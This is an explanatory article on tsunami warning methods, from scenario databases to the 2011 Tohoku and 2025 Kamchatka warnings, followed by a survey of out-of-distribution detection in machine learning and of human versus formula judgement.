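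The method would probably do worse in a live event than on these nine tsunamis. Allen and Greenslade tested the thresholds on the same tsunamis they had used to set them, and they selected each scenario using detailed reconstructions of the rupture, which seismologists produce later. None of the nine caused serious flooding in Australia, so there was no local evidence for the 55 cm threshold. Allen and Greenslade set it just above the highest value that had warranted a marine warning and checked it against the damage around the Indian Ocean in 2004, where it worked in most areas.

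### The envelope

A more cautious method collects every plausible scenario and uses the worst outcome at each point on the coast. Galán Pérez and colleagues note that Chile uses such an envelope. In *Probabilistic tsunami forecasting for early warning*, Selva, Lorito and colleagues (2021) tested a version that adds 0.5 to the measured magnitude. It then selects the stored earthquakes of about that higher magnitude whose sources lie within half a fault length of the epicentre, and takes the highest wave any of them produces at each point.

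If the collection includes both Mentawai ruptures, Padang gets a warning. The resulting map may not match any tsunami that could happen, since the forecasts for two neighbouring towns may come from different earthquakes. That doesn't matter much for evacuation, because each town needs to know its own worst case. The safety margin is large because an increase of 0.5 in magnitude multiplies the seismic moment by 5.6.

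Several Mediterranean centres use an even simpler tool, a table called a decision matrix, which converts an earthquake's magnitude, depth and distance from the coast into an alert level without simulating any waves. It is fast, but a small change in a measurement can cause a large change in the warning. When an earthquake struck near the Greek island of Samos in 2020, the first magnitude estimates varied around 7.0, a boundary in the Italian centre's matrix. Selva and colleagues calculated that the matrix would put 297 coastal points on alert just below that boundary and 1,107 just above it.

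### Several sensors and a ranked list

GITEWS, the German-Indonesian system, narrows the choice by comparing each scenario with several kinds of measurement. Its software calculates a mismatch score:

mismatch = w₁s(d₁) + w₂s(d₂) + … + wₙs(dₙ)

Each d is the difference between a measurement and the value stored in the scenario, such as the distance in kilometres between the two epicentres. The function s converts that difference to a number between 0 and 1, so that the software can add differences measured in different units, such as kilometres and metres of wave height. The weights w add up to 1 and determine how much each measurement counts. The software treats any difference within a set margin of uncertainty as zero. For large earthquakes the margin around the epicentre is wide, because the rupture may extend far from it. A mismatch of 0 means that the scenario agrees with all the measurements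 it can be compared with, within their margins.

A scenario can reach a low score on very little evidence, so the duty officer also sees two figures. The reliability index is the share of the network's sensors that have delivered data, so it is 0.1 if 2 of 20 have reported. The skill is the share of those data that the software could compare with the scenario. For example, a scenario without simulated GPS readings has a lower skill once GPS data arrive.

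The officer receives a list of the scenarios that are almost tied for the best score. In a constructed example by Behrens and colleagues, earthquake data alone left 72 scenarios on the list, and adding one ocean sensor cut it to 5. The software also checks whether the scenarios have the same consequences. If Padang floods in all 72, the officer can issue the warning without knowing which scenario is right. The software proposes warning levels, but the officer makes the decision.

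The example illustrates the method but doesn't show how well it works in a real earthquake. The reliability index also has a weakness, because it counts the sensors that have reported whether or not their readings are correct. If a violent earthquake pushes ten instruments beyond their range and they keep transmitting, the index still rises.

### A probability forecast

Selva and colleagues keep all the plausible scenarios and weight each by how likely it is. For any wave height x at a point on the coast, they calculate

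P(wave > x) = Σ P(wave > x | scenario) × P(scenario | measurements),

where Σ means adding up over all the scenarios. Suppose there are only three, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and that their chances of sending a wave of more than 1 m to a certain harbour are 5%, 40% and 90%. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 24%. The most likely scenario alone would have suggested 5%.

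For a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Algeria in 2003, the calculation combined about 15,000 scenarios. Early measurements do not show the direction or type of the fault, so the software estimates them from the region's geology and past earthquakes. The forecast takes less than two minutes. Officials choose in advance which percentile of the forecast will set the alert. The median gives a central estimate, while the 99th percentile gives a height that the wave has a 1% chance of exceeding. Selva and colleagues favour leaving this choice to officials because scientists can estimate the waves, but deciding how many false alarms to accept is political.

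The comparison of the methods covered all twelve Mediterranean earthquakes that had triggered alerts at the Italian centre since 2015, plus the Algerian one. At each point with an observation, an alert counted as missed if its level was lower than the observed wave called for, and as false if it was higher.

| Method | Correct | Missed | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| Envelope or decision matrix | 42% | 3% | 55% |
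| Probability forecast, median | 85% | 14% | Under 1% |
| Probability forecast, 99th percentile | 46% | Under 1% | 53% |

(The figures are approximate, and a few follow from the others by subtraction.)

Moving from the best match to the envelope prevents 8 missed alerts in every 100 and adds 52 false ones, so the change is worthwhile if a missed alert does at least 6.5 times as much harm as a false one. That ratio is plausible where lives are at stake, but false alarms can also do serious harm. *Tsunami forecasting: The next wave* (Monastersky, 2012) reports that Hawaii evacuated its beaches and low-lying coast in 1986 for a wave about 15 cm high, at a cost of some $40 million. The designers of GITEWS feared that people in Indonesia would ignore warnings after a few false ones.

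The probability forecast was no more accurate than the best match when officials used the median. But it lets officials see how much caution they are choosing and vary it by action. They might, for example, use a lower percentile to evacuate a city than to pause an industrial plant. The sample is small, and seven of the thirteen earthquakes caused no measurable tsunami. Selva and colleagues also applied the method to the magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Chile in 2010, and the observed waves fell within the forecast range.

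All these methods can fail if the first magnitude estimate is badly wrong. The probability forecast leaves out scenarios more than about two standard deviations from the measurements. If a centre measured a magnitude of 7.9 and put the standard deviation at 0.2, the forecast would include earthquakes up to about 8.3 and the envelope would use scenarios of about 8.4, so both would leave out a magnitude 9 earthquake.

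### The 2011 Tohoku warning

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake began off north-eastern Japan. The Japan Meteorological Agency first estimated its magnitude at 7.9. The software retrieved the closest stored scenario, and at 14:49 the agency issued a tsunami warning that forecast waves of 6 m in Miyagi and 3 m in the neighbouring prefectures of Iwate and Fukushima.

The estimate was low because the scale the agency used is based on the strongest shaking with a period (the time the ground takes to move back and forth once) of up to about five seconds. This shaking arrives early and is easy to measure. In a very large earthquake, though, the rupture spreads for minutes along hundreds of kilometres of fault, and most of the extra energy goes into slower waves. The fast shaking is hardly stronger than in a magnitude 8, so the scale saturates, or stops rising, at around 8. A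 magnitude 9.0 earthquake has about 45 times the seismic moment of a 7.9.

The agency's staff knew about saturation but saw no reason to suspect it. Research had led them to expect an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area, and the Japan Meteorological Agency explains that they considered the figures appropriate because the location and magnitude were both close to those expected. But the scale would also have produced a value near 8 for a magnitude 9 earthquake, so staff could not tell from the reading whether this was the expected earthquake or a far larger one. A close match between an event and a familiar scenario is good evidence only if a different event would have matched less well. To check the estimate, staff needed a measurement that would keep rising with the size of the earthquake.

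The agency had planned such a check. About 15 minutes after an earthquake, it normally calculates the moment magnitude, which accounts for slow waves and does not saturate. This time the shaking had exceeded the range of most of the necessary seismometers in Japan. A pressure sensor on the seabed registered an unexpectedly large change in sea level at 14:58, but the agency had no established procedure for using it to update a warning. At about 15:10, a GPS buoy 10 km off the coast of Iwate rose sharply, and staff used that reading to raise the forecasts.

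| Prefecture | Forecast at 14:50 | Forecast at 15:14 | Forecast at 15:31 | Highest gauge reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iwate | 3 m | 6 m | Over 10 m | At least 8.5 m |
| Miyagi | 6 m | Over 10 m | Over 10 m | At least 8.6 m |
| Fukushima | 3 m | 6 m | Over 10 m | At least 9.3 m |

The waves were probably higher than the gauges recorded, because they damaged the gauges or cut off their data. Traces left by the water near the gauge at Ofunato, in Iwate, reached 16 m, and Monastersky reports waves of more than 20 m at other sites. Ozaki (2011), in *Outline of the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake*, puts the arrival of the first large waves at around 15:30, so some of the people who heard the 15:14 upgrade had about a quarter of an hour before the waves arrived. The agency raised or widened its warnings seven times. By the time it obtained a magnitude of 8.8, about 50 minutes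 after the earthquake, it had already used sea-level readings to forecast waves of over 10 m.

About 20,000 people died or went missing. The agency concluded that the low forecasts may have led some people to think the sea walls would protect them. It had also reported a first wave of 0.2 m at one gauge, which may have persuaded others that the danger was small. Ken-Ichi Sato, the emergency manager of Kesennuma, a city in Miyagi, ordered an evacuation after hearing the 6 m forecast. The water there reached 9 m, and 1,031 people died. Sato told Monastersky that an accurate forecast would have let the city make sure people went high enough.

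### The 2013 redesign

The agency could not wait 15 minutes for a more accurate magnitude, so it kept the three-minute target and added checks for saturation that run before the first warning. One check estimates the moment magnitude from instruments that record strong shaking without going out of range. Applied to the 2011 recordings, it gave 8.8 within 140 seconds. Other checks measure the strength of the slow waves and the size of the area that shook violently, which was far larger in 2011 than in a magnitude 8.0 earthquake in 2003.

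If a check suggests that the first estimate is too low, the agency replaces it with the maximum possible magnitude for the region around the epicentre (Ozaki, Nagaoka and colleagues, *Tsunami Warning Improvement*). The bulletin then describes the expected waves as "Huge" or "High" and may compare them to the 2011 disaster. A figure such as 3 m would suggest that the agency knew more than it did, and people might compare it with the height of their sea wall. The agency gives numbers after about 15 minutes, when staff have a better magnitude estimate and readings from the sea. It also no longer publishes the heights of small early waves while a serious warning is in force, and instead announces that it is "currently observing" them.

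In this safe fallback, the agency substitutes the maximum while it still doesn't know how large the earthquake was, so the fallback doesn't improve the match. Officials chose the substitute and the wording long before the event, so it doesn't rely on free human judgement either. They accepted more false alarms to avoid a first warning that was too low, partly because a power cut could prevent a corrected one from reaching people.

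The fallback still depends on what seismologists believe a region can produce. If the agency had used the largest earthquake it expected off Miyagi in 2011, it would have replaced a magnitude of 7.9 with about 8. The preset maximum has to allow for earthquakes larger than any on record nearby.

### Kamchatka, July 2025

An earthquake of magnitude 8.8 struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula at 08:24 Japanese time on 30 July 2025. It was too far from Japan for the three-minute procedure, so the agency used magnitude estimates from the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii. These were too low at first. McCreery's *PTWC Response as a PTWS TSP* gives them as 8.0 after 10 minutes and 8.7 after 52.

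AFP's *Japan warns of tsunami waves up to 1m after quake* (2025) reported that the Japanese agency issued an advisory for waves of up to 1 m at 08:37. At 09:40 the agency raised this to a tsunami warning along much of the Pacific coast, with waves of up to 3 m now forecast, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by Prime Minister ISHIBA Shigeru Regarding the Tsunami* (2025). The first waves reached Hokkaido at 10:16. As in 2011, the agency had matched the event to a scenario that was much too small, but the distance gave it time to correct the error. Since the warning gave a height in metres, the agency evidently did not use the "Huge" fallback, so the event did not test it.

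The warning was somewhat cautious. The highest wave measured in Japan was 141 cm, at Kuji in Iwate, and Japan Meteorological Agency (2025) lists no other gauge reading above 1 m, the level that calls for a warning instead of an advisory. The water may have risen higher in places without a gauge. The Standard's *Japan lifts tsunami advisory after Russia quake* reports that officials told almost two million people to move to higher ground, and it reports only one death, of a woman whose car fell from a cliff as she tried to escape. Another 12 people were injured, according to Japan Meteorological Agency's *2025年７月30日 ロシア、カムチャツカ半島東方沖の地震* (2025).

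*NWPTAC Introduction* (Okagaki, 2026) sets out three successive versions of the forecast that the Japanese agency sent to other countries around the north-west Pacific after the same earthquake. For Severo-Kurilsk, a Russian town south of Kamchatka, the stored scenarios gave waves of 0.3 to 1 m at magnitude 8.0 and 1 to 3 m at magnitude 8.7. A simulation of the actual earthquake, also at magnitude 8.7, gave 5 to 10 m. Correcting the magnitude had therefore removed only part of the difference between the stored and simulated waves. The stored scenarios gave lower waves even though the agency assumes the type of fault that causes the largest tsunamis.

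The simulation may not have been more accurate everywhere. It raised the forecast for Guam to between 1 and 3 m, but the agency's list of the main foreign gauges that recorded 1 m or more does not include Guam. The agency also sent the simulation's results 115 minutes after the earthquake, compared with 20 minutes for the first forecast from the database.

Russia's own centre started from a much worse estimate. *Tsunami 30.07.2025 Kamchatka*, a Russian timeline of the event, gives the centre's first magnitude estimate as 7.0, yet the centre issued a tsunami warning about six minutes after the earthquake. A warning to leave the coast can be right even when the estimate behind it would lead to a very poor match with a stored scenario.

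### Matching the condition instead of the event

Tsunami centres usually start by asking what kind of earthquake has occurred, and nuclear plants once took a similar approach. Each event-based procedure covered a particular fault, such as a broken pipe or a failed pump, so operators had to identify the fault before they could choose the procedure. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, adds that even a correct diagnosis did not help much if the equipment named in the procedure was out of order.

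In March 1979, equipment failed at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and the operators misdiagnosed the problem. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve in the reactor's cooling system then stuck open, letting coolant escape. A light on the control panel suggested this valve had closed, and a gauge suggested the system held too much water. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. *Operating experience*, an online guide to reactor procedures, describes how the industry afterwards adopted symptom-based procedures, which do not require operators to identify the original fault.

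Symptom-based procedures begin with the plant's condition. In Westinghouse reactors, for instance, operators check whether the chain reaction has stopped, the core is cool enough, the plant can remove heat, the reactor vessel and containment building are sound, and enough coolant remains. If the core is too hot, they restore cooling with whatever equipment works, and they can look for the cause later. These few checks can cover a very large number of faults and combinations of faults, including some no engineer has imagined. Operators still use event-specific procedures when they can identify the fault, because a response designed for a particular fault, such as a burst pipe, usually deals with it more efficiently.

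This approach depends on instruments that show the plant's true condition. At Three Mile Island, the misleading gauge measured a symptom, so a procedure that relied on it alone could have led to the same mistake. In 2011, the Tohoku tsunami flooded the electrical equipment at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and operators in two of the control areas lost most of their readings. They could not match the plant's condition to anything until they restored some power.

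There must also be an action that helps regardless of the cause. Cooling an overheated core is nearly always right, and so is moving uphill from a large wave. Driving offers fewer such actions. Slowing down is a sensible response to poor visibility, whether the cause is fog or a dirty camera, but stopping can be dangerous on a freeway.

The most direct symptom of a tsunami is a change in sea level. In 2011, staff in Japan used a buoy reading to raise their forecasts without knowing the earthquake's true magnitude. Sensors at sea can also detect waves from landslides, which an earthquake database omits. The Korea Meteorological Administration acknowledged after the Kamchatka earthquake that a real tsunami may not match its stored scenarios, and it plans to include observed waves in its warnings. The drawback is that warnings based on measurements have to wait for a wave to reach a sensor.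 Monastersky reports that the seabed network Japan began planning after 2011 would give people on the coast 5 to 20 minutes.

People near the source of a tsunami may have to act on the shaking they feel. Costas Synolakis, a tsunami researcher, told Monastersky that anyone on the coast should evacuate if the ground shakes for more than 30 seconds. People can follow that rule without a database or a magnitude, but it doesn't protect them from a tsunami caused by a distant earthquake or a collapsing volcano, because they may not notice any shaking.

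## Detecting inputs that fit no known pattern

A classifier or nearest-match search returns an answer even when nothing in its training data or stored scenarios resembles the input. Designers therefore add a novelty detector, a test that flags such inputs. A typical detector scores each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A detector that guesses gets 50%, and one that separates the two groups perfectly gets 100%.

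### Declared operating limits

The simplest check uses limits that designers set before the system goes into service. A company might declare that its cars drive only in certain cities, below a certain speed and never in heavy snow. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) quotes the European aviation regulator's definition, which includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. The computer only has to compare its position, clock and weather readings with these limits, and anyone can check afterwards whether it did so correctly.

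But a system can fail inside its limits. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car built for Europe whose software may misread a rare European traffic sign because it appeared in only a few training images. That sign is within the car's limits, while a Chinese sign would be outside them. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot write a full specification of the task, so any list of limits will leave things out. Larwood and colleagues warn that a system may also be unable to tell when it has reached the edge of its domain, and they describe checking that the limits are right as an open research question.

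### Distance and density

A scenario database can be used to test whether an event is new by measuring its distance to the nearest stored case. A warning centre could use a mismatch score like the one in GITEWS and flag any event for which the best scenario still scores badly. This works only if the score includes the variables that matter. A score based on location and magnitude alone would not have flagged the 2016 Fukushima earthquake, despite its unfamiliar fault direction. A wrong measurement can also make a new event look familiar, so the Japanese agency now checks separately for underestimated magnitudes.

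For images, the distance between raw pixels is of little use, since a passing cloud changes nearly every pixel in a street scene. Engineers instead compare features, the numbers that a neural network calculates on the way to its answer. One method measures how far an image's features are from those of its nearest neighbours in the training set. Another estimates where the training images are dense. It treats each class as a cloud of points with a centre μ and a spread Σ, and gives an image with features z the score

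novelty = the smallest value, over all classes, of (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The squared Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread of the training images in each direction, so a given difference counts for less in directions where the images vary more.

Both methods depend on features that the network learned for another purpose. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis method detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The network didn't need features that separate cats from dogs to tell cats from trucks, so it represented dogs much like cats. In larger networks, keeping only the most useful features improved the method by more than 10 percentage points. But the researchers needed examples of the novel images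 to find those features, and the features that helped with one kind of novelty made the detector worse at others.

Detection methods can also do worse on inputs that look more unusual. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied a skin lesion classifier trained on images without ink marks. The Mahalanobis method was much better at detecting red ink, which resembles a lesion, than black ink, which doesn't (its AUROC was 31.5% higher for red). They found the same tendency in most of the 40 methods they tested. Changing the colour of other marks in the photographs confirmed that colour was responsible. Their explanation is that colour varies a lot among the training images, so the method discounts differences in colour, however striking they look to a person.

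A more direct approach is to train a model that estimates how probable an input is. But an improbable input may still be of a familiar kind. To judge whether an input comes from a different source, a detector would also need the input's probability under that source, which nobody has in advance. Li and colleagues found that some models became better at detecting novel inputs as the researchers made them fit the familiar data less well.

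### Low confidence

Many detectors use the classifier's own confidence and raise an alarm when it is low. This catches ambiguous inputs better than novel ones, as a small invented case shows. Suppose a mail sorter tells handwritten 1s from 7s only by the length of the top stroke. In training, the stroke averages 2 mm for 1s and 6 mm for 7s, with a standard deviation of 1.4 mm for each. For a stroke of b millimetres, the classifier calculates

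P(7) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(b − 4))),

and gives the rest of the probability to 1, since it has no option for "neither".

| Input | Top stroke | P(7) | Distance from the nearest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 7 | 6 mm | 98% | 0 standard deviations |
| Smudged digit | 4 mm | 50% | 1.4 |
| Hindi letter | 13 mm | Over 99.9999% | 5 |
| Capital T | 6 mm | 98% | 0 |

The classifier's confidence is lowest for the smudged digit, which is a familiar kind of input, and highest for the Hindi letter, which never appeared in training. This happens because confidence here measures only how far the length of the top stroke is from the 4 mm boundary, and the Hindi letter has a long line along the top. A detector that measures distance from the training data would easily flag the Hindi letter. Neither method would flag the capital T, because its top stroke is as long as an average 7's and the sorter uses no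 other feature.

A classifier can be more confident about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a classifier to recognise surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. When it labelled an instrument a "grasper" in familiar images, its average confidence was 79%. On images from robotic surgery on pigs, which showed different instruments, its average confidence in that label was 94%. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on everyday photographs. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images, the confidence-based methods failed to flag more than 60% of the novel ones. These methods also gave low scores to many familiar photographs because they showed several objects and had more than one correct label.

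Confidence is still worth measuring, because low confidence indicates likely errors on familiar inputs. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, proved that the best rule for rejecting inputs uses a weighted sum of measures of expected error and novelty. The weights depend on how serious each type of mistake is.

### Disagreement among models and sensors

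Engineers can train several models on the same task and treat disagreement among them as a warning. The idea is that training makes the models agree on familiar inputs but not necessarily on unfamiliar ones. *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy and Ren, 2022) reports that combinations of models trained in different ways detected unfamiliar skin conditions better than combinations of models of one kind.

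Models that learn from the same data share its gaps. Every version of the mail sorter would put its boundary near 4 mm, so all of them would classify the Hindi letter as a 7 with high confidence. Li and colleagues estimated the range of models that would fit a set of training images. As they added familiar images, the range narrowed and the method became worse at detecting novel ones. A company that keeps collecting ordinary driving data could weaken its detector in this way while improving its cars.

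Comparing independent sensors can reveal errors that no single sensor would. An aircraft might compare the runway position its camera software finds with the one it calculates from satellite navigation and a map. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, even if the software cannot tell which. Dario and colleagues note that such cross-checks are hard to arrange for vision, because engineers have no simple alternative to a neural network for interpreting an image. Sensors can also agree about a situation that is new to the system. A car's camera, radar and laser scanner may all correctly locate the people in a parade, but the car may still have no suitable response. One event can also disable many sensors at once, as the 2011 earthquake did to seismometers in Japan.

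A machine that acts in steps can also detect unfamiliar inputs by comparing what it expected with what happened. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations (2026)* describes a detector for robots that estimates how far a task has advanced and checks whether progress has stalled. In tests on two kinds of disturbance that rival detectors had not been trained on, it had an AUROC of 87% when judging each new plan and 96% when judging a whole attempt. The extra accuracy comes from waiting, which is usually practical for a robot stacking boxes but often not for a car. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees (2026)* applies a similar idea to driving by tracking errors in a car's predictions of how traffic will move. In that setting, a stricter limit on false alarms often slows detection.

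### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is out of pattern, and that a detector catches 95% of those inputs but also flags 5% of the rest. Among a million inputs, 100 are out of pattern, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 49,995 false alarms, which is 5% of the other 999,900. Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, or about 1 in 527. In general,

share of alarms that are real = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f),

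where r is the share of inputs that are out of pattern, c is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false-alarm rate.

When out-of-pattern inputs are very rare, the false-alarm rate affects the share of alarms that are real far more than the catch rate does. Suppose 100 of every million inputs are out-of-pattern, and a detector catches 95 of them with a 5% false-alarm rate. Catching all 100 would raise the share of real alarms to only 1 in 501. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% instead would leave about 100 false alarms per million inputs, and nearly half of the 195 alarms would be real.

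A false-alarm rate of 0.01% is hard to reach because raising the threshold to prevent false alarms also makes the detector miss more novel inputs. The confidence-based methods that Li and colleagues tested caught fewer than 40% of novel images, even with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If 1 input in 10,000 were novel, at most about 1 in 1,250 of their alarms would be real. Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their mistakes were independent, because two false-alarm rates of 1% would combine to 0.01%. But detectors that use the same features tend to be wrong about the same inputs, and the pair would miss any novel input that either one missed.

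To be 95% confident that a detector's false alarm rate is no higher than 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 familiar inputs with no false alarms. To measure the catch rate on 100 natural out-of-pattern inputs, the tester would have to search through about a million inputs.

A larger share of alarms is real where unfamiliar inputs are common. Guha Roy and Ren report that hundreds of skin conditions, each too rare for a classifier to learn separately, together made up about 20% of the cases in one dermatology study. With the same 95% catch rate and 5% false-alarm rate, about 83% of alarms in that clinic would be real. In their test set, 937 of the 2,129 images showed unfamiliar conditions, so about 94% of alarms would be real. A designer who relied on that test would badly overestimate the share of real alarms on a stream with 1 novel input in 10,000. Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers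 specify a required catch rate and false-alarm rate instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". Both numbers should be based on how often novel inputs are likely to occur.

### Corrupted images and real novelty

Researchers often create test images by blurring familiar pictures or adding artificial fog. *TASTE (2026)*, for example, uses a collection with 19 types of corruption, each at five strengths. These images are easy to make, but a blurred cat is still a cat, and the classifier may label it correctly. If an animal belongs to none of the classifier's classes, every label the classifier can give is wrong. A high score on blurred images is therefore weak evidence that a detector would notice such an animal.

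In OpenMIBOOD, Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on 14 sets of medical images and separated changes in appearance, such as smoke in a surgical video, from changes in content, such as a different type of tumour. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors on images related to the training set but different enough to make the classifier unreliable.

| Method | Tissue samples | Surgical instruments | Brain scans |
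|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 56% | 50% | 54% |
| Nearest neighbours | 62% | 55% | 98% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer of the network | 63% | 76% | 96% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 92% | 97% | 99% |

Gutbrod and colleagues caution that the strong result in the last row may mislead. Many of the novel images also came from different equipment, and the early layers of a network respond to simple properties such as edges and colours, which change with the equipment. The method separated tissue samples almost perfectly when they came from a new species, laboratory and scanner, but did much worse when only the type of cell was new. A detector with excellent test scores could therefore miss an unfamiliar disease in a hospital that uses the same scanner for every patient. The method's designers also gave it an advantage by setting the weight of each layer using examples of both familiar and novel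 images.

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection (2026)* reports a harder test, in which the familiar objects looked unusual and the novel ones looked clean. A detector that reacts to appearance will flag the familiar objects and miss the novel ones. AUROCs ranged from 49.8% to 80.1%, with most in the 60s. The paper's own method, which examines an object's parts and how they fit together, scored highest. Detection is also harder when the new classes closely resemble the old ones. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data (2026)*, one detector reached about 95% on an easy set of nature photographs and about 73% on a set of closely related classes.

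Some of the older test sets are flawed. *ClusterMine (2025)* cites an estimate that a popular set of "novel" photographs overlaps in content with the familiar classes by almost 60%, so a detector can be marked wrong for a correct answer. Designers also cannot simply choose the top-ranked detector from a published comparison. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus (2026)* found that the best detector changed with the kind of images that counted as familiar, and Gutbrod and colleagues found that rankings from everyday photographs did not hold for medical images.

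Detection improves slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues tested networks of many sizes, including one trained on internet-scale data. On their harder test, even with the largest network's features, no detector could reduce the error to 5%, because some novel images had features indistinguishable from those of familiar ones.

### What no detector can guarantee

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, without assumptions about what novel inputs look like, no algorithm trained only on familiar inputs can match the best possible detector arbitrarily closely for every kind of novel input, however much data it has.

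Suppose the mail sorter receives a 9 mm stroke, longer than any in its training data. The stroke may be a 7 from someone with large handwriting or a letter from another alphabet. The training data are the same in both cases, so any rule based on them that is right in one case is wrong in the other. If novel and familiar inputs can look identical, like the capital T and the 7, even perfect knowledge of the familiar inputs would not help.

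Fang and colleagues showed that, for detectors of limited complexity, detection can remain impossible even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs never overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the limit on complexity and showed that the result holds even if the algorithm can request any number of examples before it stops.

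Detection becomes possible if designers can assume more, for example that every novel input lies at least some minimum distance from every familiar one. Garov and Chaudhuri's method then accepts an input only if it is closer than that to a training example. It never accepts a novel input, and it raises fewer false alarms as training examples cover more of the familiar region. Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that detection is learnable when novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. In a longer paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they extended their results to AUC (also called AUROC) and advised against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

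These theorems rule out a guarantee that a detector will catch every possible kind of novelty, but detectors can still be useful. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors often do better in practice because real data have helpful structure. However, a designer has to decide what counts as far from known patterns, and in which variables, and the detector cannot check whether that decision is right.

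### Testing with withheld categories

Engineers can test how a detector handles unfamiliar inputs by hiding whole categories of event from the system during training. Hiding a random tenth of the images isn't enough, because the rest would contain the same categories. For a driving system, engineers could remove every scene in which a police officer directs traffic, train the system and its detector on the remaining scenes, and set the alarm threshold without looking at the hidden ones. They would then measure how many hidden scenes raise an alarm and how many ordinary scenes do. They could repeat the test with other categories, such as parades or flooded roads, and score each one separately, because an average could obscure a category that the detector misses completely.

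Guha Roy and Ren trained a classifier to recognise 26 skin conditions that had at least 100 images each. They split 199 rarer conditions into 68 for training, 66 for adjusting the system and 65 for the final test. Training on some rare conditions was meant to help the system recognise others as rare. A standard method, which puts all the rare training conditions into a single "other" class, reached an AUROC of 75.6%. Their own method, which also learned to tell the rare conditions apart, reached 79.4%. Because the system had never seen the rare conditions in the test, both figures are more informative than a score on blurred images of skin.

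The result still depends on how much the hidden categories resemble the ones used in training. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly classed bottles and cans as "other" because they look like cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A test that withheld only bottles and cans would have missed this failure.

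Large pretrained models are also hard to test on unfamiliar inputs. A company can remove every image of a parade from its own data, but a model pretrained on internet images has probably seen thousands of parades. Anthony and colleagues left such models out of their study because the pretraining data probably included the study's test images or similar ones.

Even a perfect test result covers only the categories that somebody thought to withhold. A detector that catches all 20 hidden categories could still miss up to about 14% of similar categories, at 95% confidence. That figure assumes that future surprises resemble a random draw from the tester's list, but an unforeseen event is not on the list. A detector that had passed every such test on earthquakes would still have missed the 2018 Anak Krakatau tsunami, because there was no large earthquake to give it any input.

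## How well people judge rare cases

An alarm from a novelty detector is a reason to doubt the system's answer, but it doesn't show that an operator's answer would be better. Deferral helps only if operators do better than the alternatives on the inputs they receive, and their average accuracy can be a poor predictor of that. Suppose a radiologist reads 95% of all scans correctly and a classifier reads 93%, but on the 100 strangest scans the classifier would get 55 right and the radiologist 50. Deferring those scans would cause five more errors, even though the radiologist is more accurate overall. Operators do get unusual cases wrong. For example, a remote agent gave the wrong answer to a Waymo car's query about a school bus.

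### Formulas and broken legs

Psychologists have compared human judgement with fixed rules for about a century. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes a 1920s study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois Parole Board. Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as his age and whether he had ever held a job, and added up the points. Of the men this score marked as safe to release, 86% kept to their parole, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Of the men the score marked as likely to break parole, 51% did, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists, who could also answer "uncertain".

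Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, collected studies comparing statistical formulas with clinicians in a 1954 book. He concluded that a formula would never predict worse than a clinician who had the same information. Later reviews mostly support him. A 2000 review covered 136 comparisons, mainly in medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly better in 63, the clinician was clearly better in 8, and the other 65 were about even. In a 2006 review of 48 comparisons, the formula did better in 52% and the clinician in 10%.

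Recht argues that the formula wins almost by definition, because these studies give the formula and the clinician the same data and score them on average performance. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 80 of them will recover. A formula that predicts recovery for all 100 is right 80 times. A clinician who also expects 80 recoveries, but guesses which patients will recover, is right about 68 times (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20). The clinician can beat 80 only by knowing something not in the record.

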